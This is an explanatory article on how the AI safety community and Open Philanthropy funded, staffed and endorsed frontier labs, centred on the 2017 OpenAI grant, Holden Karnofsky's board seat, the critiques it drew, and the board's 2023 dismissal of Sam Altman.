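# How the AI Safety Community Funded and Endorsed Frontier AI Labs, and How It Now Judges That Support

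## What is the AI safety community, and how did it support frontier labs?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, advocates and writers whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. From the 2010s on, parts of this network gave money, staff and public approval to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best-known recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters hoped that labs run or advised by careful people would make the technology safer. By November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, some prominent members of the community had turned against the company, while others worked there or defended it.

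### Who belongs to the community

People join the AI safety community informally, by reading, posting on forums, taking a job or giving money. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, describes it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The study examines those methods in web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and finds members in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. A separate camp called "AI ethics", often at odds with this one, concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause.

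The AI safety community is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, some 600 of them in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. These numbers are rough, intuitive guesses based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that every revision had raised the older figures and suspected an undercount of 50 to 100%. The count leaves out donors but includes safety teams inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the community it measures overlaps with the labs.

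Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Global poverty dominated its early surveys, and AI risk has climbed steadily since. In the 2024 survey, about 70% of roughly 1,850 respondents gave AI risk top or near-top priority, as Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* The people most involved in the movement rated AI higher than the rest did, but about the same share of all respondents gave top or near-top priority to global health and poverty, and many effective altruists care mainly about causes other than AI. The safety field is more closely tied to EA than the reverse, because EA supplied much of its early money and talent. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the two as distinct but deeply entangled, with shared donors and conferences. Some effective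 altruists have wondered whether to separate them. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, treated it as an open question whether EA should keep growing the safety field or become a separate field.

This network has no elected spokesperson, and its members disagree about who could speak for it. They disagree partly over method. Many members have played what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an inside game, taking jobs at labs, in government or at think tanks and arguing for caution from there. Protest groups such as PauseAI distrust this approach. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's US branch, objects to colleagues who sort AI companies into good and bad ones when, in de Simone's view, all of them are running the same race. The writer Anton Leicht, by contrast, worries that a mass movement would associate the community with unworkable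 proposals and make its experts less credible.

Employment and money make the disagreement worse, since a researcher on a lab's payroll can hardly speak for people who want the lab to stop. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, extends the complaint to the whole EA movement and wants "humanists" to lead instead. People also disagree about how hard the safety problem is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks its methods can handle the dangers, serious as they are, while someone who thinks the dangers go well beyond those methods will find the outlook grim whichever lab leads.

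### The main actors

Much of the philanthropic money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff and relies on Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that compares causes, investigates possible recipients and recommends where the foundation should give. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

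Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (The Brussels Times, *Skype co-founder fears human extinction due to AI*, 2026). He also led Anthropic's first funding round. In December 2026 he told the BBC that the use of AI to build more AI "needs to stop" (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026).

80,000 Hours, named for the length of a typical career, was founded by Ben Todd and William MacAskill in July 2011 to help people choose careers that do a lot of good, according to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*. It relies on donations, gives free advice and runs a widely used job board. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Under the plan in 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*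 (2025), it would do less to build the EA community and little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, and because it did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Anthropic now employs more than 5,000 people, several times the 2025 estimate for the entire safety field.

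### Four kinds of support

**Grants.** A lab that receives a grant does not have to repay the money or give up any ownership. That suited OpenAI in its early years, since a non-profit has no shares to sell. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for the lab over three years. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant "is not an investment". The money was general support, which a recipient can spend as it sees fit.

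**Share purchases.** An investor who buys new shares also puts cash into the lab, but then owns part of the company and profits if it grows. Labs can raise more this way than through grants, because people who expect a return can supply sums that no donor could. Anthropic's first round raised $124 million, according to the EA Forum, about four times the OpenAI grant. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, roughly sixteen times everything Moskovitz and Tuna have given through Good Ventures to all causes. Unlike a donor, a shareholder may lose money if the lab slows down for the sake of safety.

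The safety community also supplied labs with staff. Money cannot quickly produce people who have spent years thinking about how AI systems go wrong. If the 2022 estimate is anywhere near right, about 300 people worldwide then did technical safety research full time, so a lab that employed thirty of them would have had a tenth of the supply. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community, and many from effective altruism. People have continued to move to labs since. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the grantmaker after more than six years to help design Claude's character. Unlike money, staff can also leave and say why. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did so in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing.

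**Endorsement.** A career adviser can list a lab's vacancies, a respected researcher can praise its safety work, and a funder can join its board. Each of these gives the lab a reputation for responsibility that it could not credibly claim for itself, and that helps it with recruits, lawmakers and customers. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that 80,000 Hours has suggested work at frontier companies in several career reviews because much important safety, governance and security work happens there. This support was never unconditional. The article sums up the organisation's view as "it's complicated" and says that events since the first version, of June 2023, had made it more concerned. Association can also harm the endorser. In a note to its 2017 grant page, Open Philanthropy observed that a funder who provides a large share of an organisation's budget may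 seem more responsible for its actions than the funder would like. Critics of the inside game call it "safetywashing" when a lab uses the presence of safety advocates as cover while it continues to develop more powerful models.

In practice, labs received several kinds of support at once. With the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected more from that partnership than from the money.

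### Why people who feared advanced AI helped to build it

Supporters of the labs generally believe that someone will build advanced AI whatever they do, so it is better to have careful people among the leaders. They also argue that safety work needs access to the strongest models and to the people who make them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected companies at the front of the field to be essential for creating an environment in which researchers could work on safety, for giving that work legitimacy, and for shaping policy once very powerful AI came into view, and it wanted a close relationship with one of them early. Anthropic's own theory is the "race to the top", in which a careful company that succeeds commercially forces its rivals to compete on safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, grants that commercial success may also bring influence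 over policy. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), which is also critical, summarizes the labs' case as the claim that they cannot stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors.

### The counterfactual effect

Judging any of this support means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The difference is the support's counterfactual effect. Suppose a donor gives a young lab $10 million to train a model, but an ordinary investor would have put in the same sum six months later if the donor had refused. Then the gift only made the model arrive six months earlier. If the donor insisted on a safety team and the investor would not have, the team is also part of the effect. So is the loss of whatever else the donor would have done with the money.

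The same reasoning applies to jobs. 80,000 Hours holds that people should judge a career by the additional good that results from choosing it, because someone else might have filled the post anyway, as Wikipedia's article *80,000 Hours* explains. This reduces both the credit due to a safety researcher who joins a lab and the blame due to an engineer who speeds up the lab's work, and anyone who uses the argument for one has to accept it for the other.

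Claims of this type are hard to check. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Testing that would require knowing how OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have behaved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The best available evidence is indirect: who else was ready to provide the money or take the job, and what a lab changed soon after it received support.

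### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy recommends $30 million for OpenAI, with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2021 | Anthropic launches; Jaan Tallinn leads its first funding round, of $124 million | EA Forum |
| June 2023 | 80,000 Hours publishes its review of careers at leading AI labs | Koehler |
| May 2024 | 80,000 Hours revises the review after growing more concerned | Koehler |
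| April 2025 | 80,000 Hours announces a sharper focus on AGI | 80,000 Hours |
| 3 November 2025 | Joe Carlsmith announces a move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | Carlsmith |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic over safety concerns | Nolan |
| 18 November 2026 | The Center for AI Safety and others publish the MisAnthropic Statement, which criticises Anthropic | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
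| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the stock market and raises more than $81 billion | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| Early December 2026 | Tallinn calls for a halt to AI training | Dina |

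## Why did Open Philanthropy give OpenAI $30 million?

Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety and thought a seat on the lab's board was the best way to get one. In its published reasoning, it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Within weeks, critics objected that it was strange to give safety money to a lab building powerful AI. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman argued that Open Philanthropy had really traded its good name for the seat.

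### The terms

The grant paid OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky and one other board member were to jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week to encourage alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and to press for close study of the policy problems AI might cause. He also meant to argue for high-quality basic research.

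OpenAI made the first approach, asking Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a partnership. General support could also pay for work that made OpenAI's systems more powerful, and nothing in the published terms tied the money to safety. Any protection Open Philanthropy had came from Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board.

The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's earlier spending on AI. In September 2016, Inside Philanthropy's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the funder's largest AI grant so far was $5.5 million, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had also given $1,186,000 to a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit (Open Philanthropy 2017). In 2016 it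 gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups studying the dangers of advanced AI. It had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research at the time (Open Philanthropy 2017), though it later gave the institute another $3.75 million. The three earlier grants total about $7.2 million, less than a quarter of what OpenAI received.

### The case for the grant

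Open Philanthropy had money for AI safety but could not grant it to the companies that were building AI. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), Karnofsky said that funders have an established way to build an academic field. But many of the best people and most of the prestige in AI were in industry, he added, and "we can't make a grant to Google Brain", then one of Google's AI research groups. OpenAI could accept a grant because it was a non-profit.

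On the grant page, Open Philanthropy set three conditions for a lab worth building a close relationship with. The lab had to be working explicitly towards transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did), advancing the state of the art, and employing top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind met these conditions best. Vicarious, a start-up whose board Moskovitz has served on, was a possible third, but Open Philanthropy felt it knew too little about the company's work.

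Open Philanthropy hoped that close involvement with a leading AI lab would lead to more safety research inside the lab and outside it. It thought researchers elsewhere could work on safety without damaging their careers if a leading lab took the subject seriously. It also hoped to learn more about AI research, get to know the leading people in the field and become better able to spread its own ideas.

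Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers and admitted that it could not easily communicate its full thinking. In the part it published, it argued that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, work on its risks would matter far more than usual, and OpenAI would quite likely have much more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. It reasoned that nobody could plan in detail for that future, but that a close relationship with a leading lab would be useful in many situations, whereas a grant for one line of research might address the wrong problem. It was also comfortable with the share of OpenAI's budget it would provide.

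The OpenAI grant fitted what Karnofsky calls hits-based giving. Like a venture capitalist, the funder accepts that nine out of ten bets may achieve nothing, as long as the tenth makes up for them. He told the June audience that the grant was "a big risky swing".

The comparison with venture capital omits the possibility that a grant to an AI lab could leave the world worse off than no grant at all, whereas an investor can lose no more than the stake. If OpenAI became extraordinarily important, good influence over it would be more valuable, but having helped it would also do more harm if it went wrong. The grant's success depended on a director being able to steer OpenAI, and one director among several can argue and vote but cannot give orders. Open Philanthropy published little on whether a director could steer the lab, beyond a list of things Karnofsky would argue for.

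Open Philanthropy said it would judge the grant by whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading groups, and how far the funder agreed with the lab's leaders about risk. It planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one before any renewal. Karnofsky told the June audience that staff normally attach probabilities to measurable predictions when they propose a grant. The public account of the OpenAI grant includes no such forecasts, so outsiders cannot score it that way.

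### Reservations about openness

Open Philanthropy put only one disagreement with OpenAI on record, and it was about openness. When OpenAI launched, it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, or might increase them if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents and misuse.

One of its sources was *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, which considers the two cases. If AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, the main worry is who controls it, and distributing it widely stops any one owner from gaining too much power. But AI might instead go quickly from below human ability to far above it (a "hard takeoff"). In that case openness is dangerous, because the most careless person has the same access as everyone else and will be the first to take the risk.

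By March 2017 OpenAI had softened its position and expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Open Philanthropy knew of no remaining "clear disagreements". It still thought its starting assumptions differed from those of OpenAI's leaders, but counted this in favour of the partnership because the two sides would have something to discuss.

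In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy also did not discuss what would happen if OpenAI, then a non-profit, one day needed investors, or whether the grant might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own". Karnofsky discussed the question of speed in June, when an audience member raised it.

### The disclosed conflicts of interest

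Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties to two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Four years later, Dario and Daniela co-founded Anthropic with others.

Open Philanthropy did not hide these ties, since it disclosed them and readers in 2017 could take them into account. The financial stakes were also limited. OpenAI had no shares at the time, so nobody in the house could profit from a rising share price, although two of them worked at OpenAI, which the grant helped fund.

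It does not show how far the friendships shaped the decision. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again before recommending the grant. At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also talked to other labs and to safety organisations, but did not publish their advice.

Karnofsky's role in approving the grant is also unclear. He told the June audience that he and Cari Tuna gave final approval to Open Philanthropy's grants. If this grant followed the usual procedure, he helped approve a grant that put him on the board of his housemates' employer. Open Philanthropy did not say whether he recused himself.

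The same difficulty affected any later evaluation. Karnofsky said the funder would judge whether safety research was improving by asking its technical advisers how good the work was. His example of useful research was a recent OpenAI paper written mainly by those same advisers. In it, a simulated robot learned to do a back flip from human judgements of its attempts.

The decision may still have been right. People who worked at OpenAI knew it better than outsiders did, and Open Philanthropy listed its "informal relationships" with OpenAI as an advantage of the partnership because they would make communication easier. But good information and loyalty to friends would both have led to the same recommendation. A named assessor with no ties to OpenAI would have helped readers judge which of the two was behind it.

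### Hoffman's objection

Hoffman made two separate arguments in the spring of 2017. He knew some of the people involved, and had once been Christiano's housemate himself.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman criticised the lab itself rather than the terms of the grant. He argued that if OpenAI's research did lead towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, a second strong lab would make a race with DeepMind more likely, and each would have a reason to skimp on safety for fear of the other. Publishing the results would also help less careful groups catch up. Hoffman thought it more likely that the research led nowhere near superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would draw money, talent and public attention away from groups that worked directly on the long-term problem, and would take up much of the time that Karnofsky had for AI safety.

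Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disagreed with people who thought Open Philanthropy had found a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI had not asked for an amount of money that mattered to it, it must have been getting something else, most likely approval. Open Philanthropy was the default place for effective altruists to send money and had already funded the other safety groups, so newcomers would take its support as a sign that OpenAI was a sound choice for people worried about AI.

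The argument is weakest where it infers from the low price that OpenAI must have received something else in return. This assumes that giving up the seat was a loss for which OpenAI would want compensation. But an organisation may offer a seat cheaply because it wants the person who will fill it. Aceso Under Glass, a commenter who was a friend of someone closely connected to both organisations, suggested at the time that OpenAI might have been glad to have Karnofsky for nothing, and have charged a fee only to make it easier to turn others away. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true, but that it added detail to his account without contradicting it. OpenAI could have asked Karnofsky for advice without taking a donation, he argued. Because it took one, visible support had to be a substantial part of what it was getting.

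Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later remembered the offer much as the friendlier commenters had imagined it. He described the attitude of Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, as more "hey would you like to join in on this?" than an attempt to sell a board seat to close a deal. He added that young companies normally give board seats to their major early funders and lose little by it. Moskovitz is not a neutral witness, and his comparison with start-ups is loose. A seat on a non-profit's board is worth more because a non-profit has no shareholders, who can usually replace a company's directors. Still, if he remembers the offer correctly, the low price of the seat needs no special explanation.

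Other readers questioned whether the price was low. One pointed out that donors had pledged the $1 billion but had not necessarily paid it, so $30 million might be a large part of the money OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman found this plausible, but replied that if the grant was large enough to matter, then Open Philanthropy was helping to expand a lab that he thought made AI more dangerous. His case against the grant therefore does not depend on the price, though this reply has force only for defenders of the grant who share his view of OpenAI.

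OpenAI showed little sign in 2017 of needing Open Philanthropy's approval. Aceso Under Glass observed that it had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted. Another commenter said they had never heard anyone claim that Open Philanthropy's involvement proved the lab was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was thinking of people who would start learning about the subject a year later and take the grant as a recommendation.

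Hoffman has the stronger argument about what the grant would signal, even if he was wrong about why the board seat was cheap, because a public partnership implies approval whether or not anyone bargained for it. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a link with a leading lab would give safety research more legitimacy. Hoffman's term for the exchange, "mutual validation", covers both effects.

### Karnofsky's answer in 2017

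At the June event, a questioner told Karnofsky of worries that OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome. Karnofsky said he had some concerns himself, but that the grant was meant less to speed up the lab as it stood than to have its shape "partly determined by our input". He believed that the founders had good intentions and were willing to give up profits to act on them.

He also rejected the idea that safety research is in a race with research that makes AI more powerful. He argued that safety research becomes easier as powerful AI gets closer, because researchers can study systems more like the ones they are concerned about. He considered the value of doing ten years of pure safety work before any progress in capabilities "quite questionable". In his view, much of the benefit of starting early came from building a community of people used to thinking about the problem, and a foothold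 in a leading lab would help with that.

The disagreement with Hoffman is about how much extra time helps researchers. If they can do little until dangerous systems are close, a lab that speeds up those systems takes away less useful research time than Hoffman feared. But even research that can only be done late takes time, and a race would leave less time between the first dangerous systems and their release. Karnofsky did not address this in his answer.

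He added that Open Philanthropy had discussed the pros and cons extensively with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, so the decision was not careless. He did not say whether either group had favoured the grant, and he acknowledged that consulting them "doesn't make it automatically right".

### The later defence and the calls for accountability

In a January 2023 podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel (2023) asked Karnofsky how he thought about giving that might do harm, such as the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky did not accept that the grant had done more harm than good. He said that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is "a bad thing", but that it is not the only consideration. He added that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and he guessed that it cared more about the risks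 than whichever company would have taken its place. In acknowledging the harm of faster progress, he conceded more than he had in 2017, when he called the idea of a race misleading.

Karnofsky then argued that even people who thought OpenAI harmful should judge the grant differently from the lab, because much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in the lab's early decisions. The reasoning is sound, since a director can do good at an organisation that does harm. But the defence then depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board, and he gave Patel no examples. His overall verdict is also garbled in the transcript, where a stray "don't" seems to have slipped into a sentence that otherwise ranks the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

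Karnofsky's general standard was that a funder should research a grant, try to foresee its risks, and go ahead if the benefits still look larger, knowing that some grants will have unintended effects.

In 2024, Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety and that Open Philanthropy should have expected this, since companies and individuals rarely turn down great wealth and power. Fowler also argued that decision makers have nothing at stake if they never suffer for terrible decisions, and so wanted everyone involved in recommending the grant, Karnofsky and Christiano in particular, kept away from future AI safety decisions.

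Other readers objected that Open Philanthropy had wanted influence over OpenAI, not faster progress there. Fowler agreed about the motive but argued that the grant had given Open Philanthropy little control, helped OpenAI look responsible and probably encouraged people to work there. Several readers thought the proposed penalty would backfire. If funders lost their positions over every failed bet, they would stop making risky ones, even those worth making. Others wanted an inquiry or a public apology first, or preferred to judge leaders by how they had treated their critics.

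A fair judgment of the people involved depends on what they could have known in 2017. Hoffman's posts count against them, because within weeks of the grant he had warned of a race between labs and of an endorsement that would mislead newcomers. Fowler's point about wealth is harder to apply to 2017, because OpenAI was still a non-profit, Karnofsky believed its founders would put profit aside, and even Hoffman did not predict that money would change OpenAI.

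## What did the seat on OpenAI's board achieve?

Karnofsky held the seat for about four and a half years, and very little of what he did with it is public. In November 2023, his successor, Helen Toner, and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and two of the other three directors lost their seats.

### Karnofsky's years on the board

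*A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled from tax filings and archived web pages, lists Karnofsky as one of six directors at the end of 2017. Over the next two years, OpenAI made the decisions that shaped it most.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter declaring that its main duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. The promise was meant to prevent a race in which labs neglect safety, and Karnofsky may well have argued for it. But Dario Amodei, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI also cared about safety and may have secured the promise without him.

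In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, with the non-profit's board in control. It is unclear who sat on the board that day, because an OpenAI blog post listed Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, while the homepage launched the same day listed Sue Yoon instead. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, Murgia (2024) explains that Microsoft received a right to some of a subsidiary's profits, up to a limit, rather than ordinary shares.

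The new company and the Microsoft deal matter most for judging what the seat achieved. Karnofsky may have helped to insist on the profit cap and the non-profit's control, or he may have gone along with a plan the executives had already settled. That plan gave staff and investors the financial stake that later worked against the board. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly what part he played.

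The little available evidence comes from the funder's side. Karnofsky told Patel in general terms that the seat had brought benefits. In an online discussion of the seat, Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure how much anyone could legally share, and added that it is hard to establish what difference one director makes on any board. Another commenter remembered hearing that someone at Open Philanthropy credited the seat with good changes but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement.

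Moskovitz's caution is reasonable because directors do much of their work in conversation, and minutes don't record when one talks a colleague out of a bad idea before a meeting. But that makes it as hard to prove the seat helped as to prove it didn't. Open Philanthropy had also set itself a tougher standard in 2017, when it said it would look for concrete differences to OpenAI's activities. Encouraging leaders to think about safety meets that standard only if they then acted differently.

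### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky resigned from the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic had launched in May, so he stayed for some months after the conflict became public. Loeber could not find the exact date of the resignation, but OpenAI replaced Karnofsky's name with Toner's on its website between October and November.

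OpenAI (2021) had announced Toner's appointment on 8 September, presenting her as an expert in AI policy. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch with $55 million. Before that she had worked for Karnofsky. Loeber inferred from this history that Karnofsky had picked her. According to Toner's interview with Murgia, which is better evidence, Karnofsky was looking for a replacement and invited her to join.

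Toner was therefore Karnofsky's successor, but Open Philanthropy did not own the seat. The grant had run for three years, and Karnofsky described the seat to Patel as one "for a few years". A reader of Loeber's timeline pointed out that the arrangement had expired by 2021, so Karnofsky could only recommend Toner, and she had no right to choose her own successor.

Toner had asked people close to the board whether it had real power to hold the company to account, and they convinced her that it did. She told Murgia that the board seemed to want someone "agreeable and practical" who would not cause trouble. At first, the role felt like sitting on the board of a start-up, where directors help out and do what the chief executive thinks is right.

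### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board had nine members when Toner joined. By July 2023 the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Republican politician Will Hurd and Zilis had left, and the remaining six directors could not agree on replacements. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were OpenAI executives. The outsiders were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

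OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director without warning. The three outsiders needed one executive's vote to do this. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He later testified that he had seen no point in acting while most of the board was plainly friendly to Altman.

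In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper on AI safety. They wrote that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed other companies to rush out products, and they credited Anthropic with avoiding hype by holding back its chatbot. Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI, then lobbied other directors to remove her. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the directors compared accounts and concluded that he had misled one of them about what another thought (*The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, reprinted by Kanebridge News). Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and at one point he supported removing Toner.

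Sutskever nevertheless took his concerns about Altman to the three outsiders. At their request he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They explained publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive.

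The directors lost control over the weekend. According to Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*, Murati joined those calling for the board to resign, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised for his part in the dismissal. The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

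A lawyer for OpenAI told the directors that they could be in breach of their duties if the company collapsed. Toner replied that its collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission". She told the Journal that she had taken the warning as intimidation, and had meant that the mission of benefiting humanity did not by definition depend on OpenAI's survival. Her reading of the charter is sound, but saying so was a poor way to win over executives trying to save their company.

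The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more open to it, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Whichever side it was, the talks probably strengthened the suspicion that the outside directors favoured a rival.

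Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, also joined. Fortune (2023) reported that D'Angelo was the only earlier director certain to keep a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

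### What the directors and OpenAI said afterwards

Toner has consistently said that the board acted because it could not trust Altman, and that it did not want to slow OpenAI's work. She gave her fullest explanation in May 2024, in remarks reported by Fortune (2024). She accused Altman of withholding information for years and in some cases "outright lying to the board". She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

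Altman reportedly told the board, for example, that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey. If that is right, trust and safety were less separate than Toner's account suggests, because a board that receives false reports about safety checks cannot supervise safety.

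OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board that month. The new directors added that the dismissal did not result from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner objected that they seemed to have asked whether the old board had to fire Altman, which she thought was the wrong test. She told Murgia that OpenAI had never disputed her specific claims. Taylor replied to Murgia that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return, which does not show whether he misled the board.

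More evidence emerged from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had relied heavily on Murati and had not checked her claims with others, including one about whether a later model had passed a safety review. This weakens the memo, but Murati herself testified at the trial in May 2026 that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

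The jury rejected Musk's case because he had sued too late, Semafor reported, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had grounds to distrust Altman. But several people who worked closely with him have now described the same problem, three of them under oath, and the case for the board's distrust is stronger than it looked in 2023.

### Was the seat worthless, wasted or outweighed?

People who think the seat was worthless can point to how little the directors knew. A director who learns about a major product from social media cannot influence its release. Toner testified that by then she was used to the board not being informed, according to the Daily Journal. No public decision from Karnofsky's years on the board shows his influence either.

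The vote of November 2023 counts against this view. Dismissing Altman required the votes of four of the six directors, and exactly four voted for it. If an ally of Altman's had held Toner's seat, the board would have split evenly and Altman would have kept his job. The seat therefore had real power at least once. It is less clear that the 2017 grant was responsible. Open Philanthropy's claim to the seat had lapsed by 2021, and in 2018 OpenAI had appointed McCauley, who also had links to effective altruist organisations, apparently without a grant.

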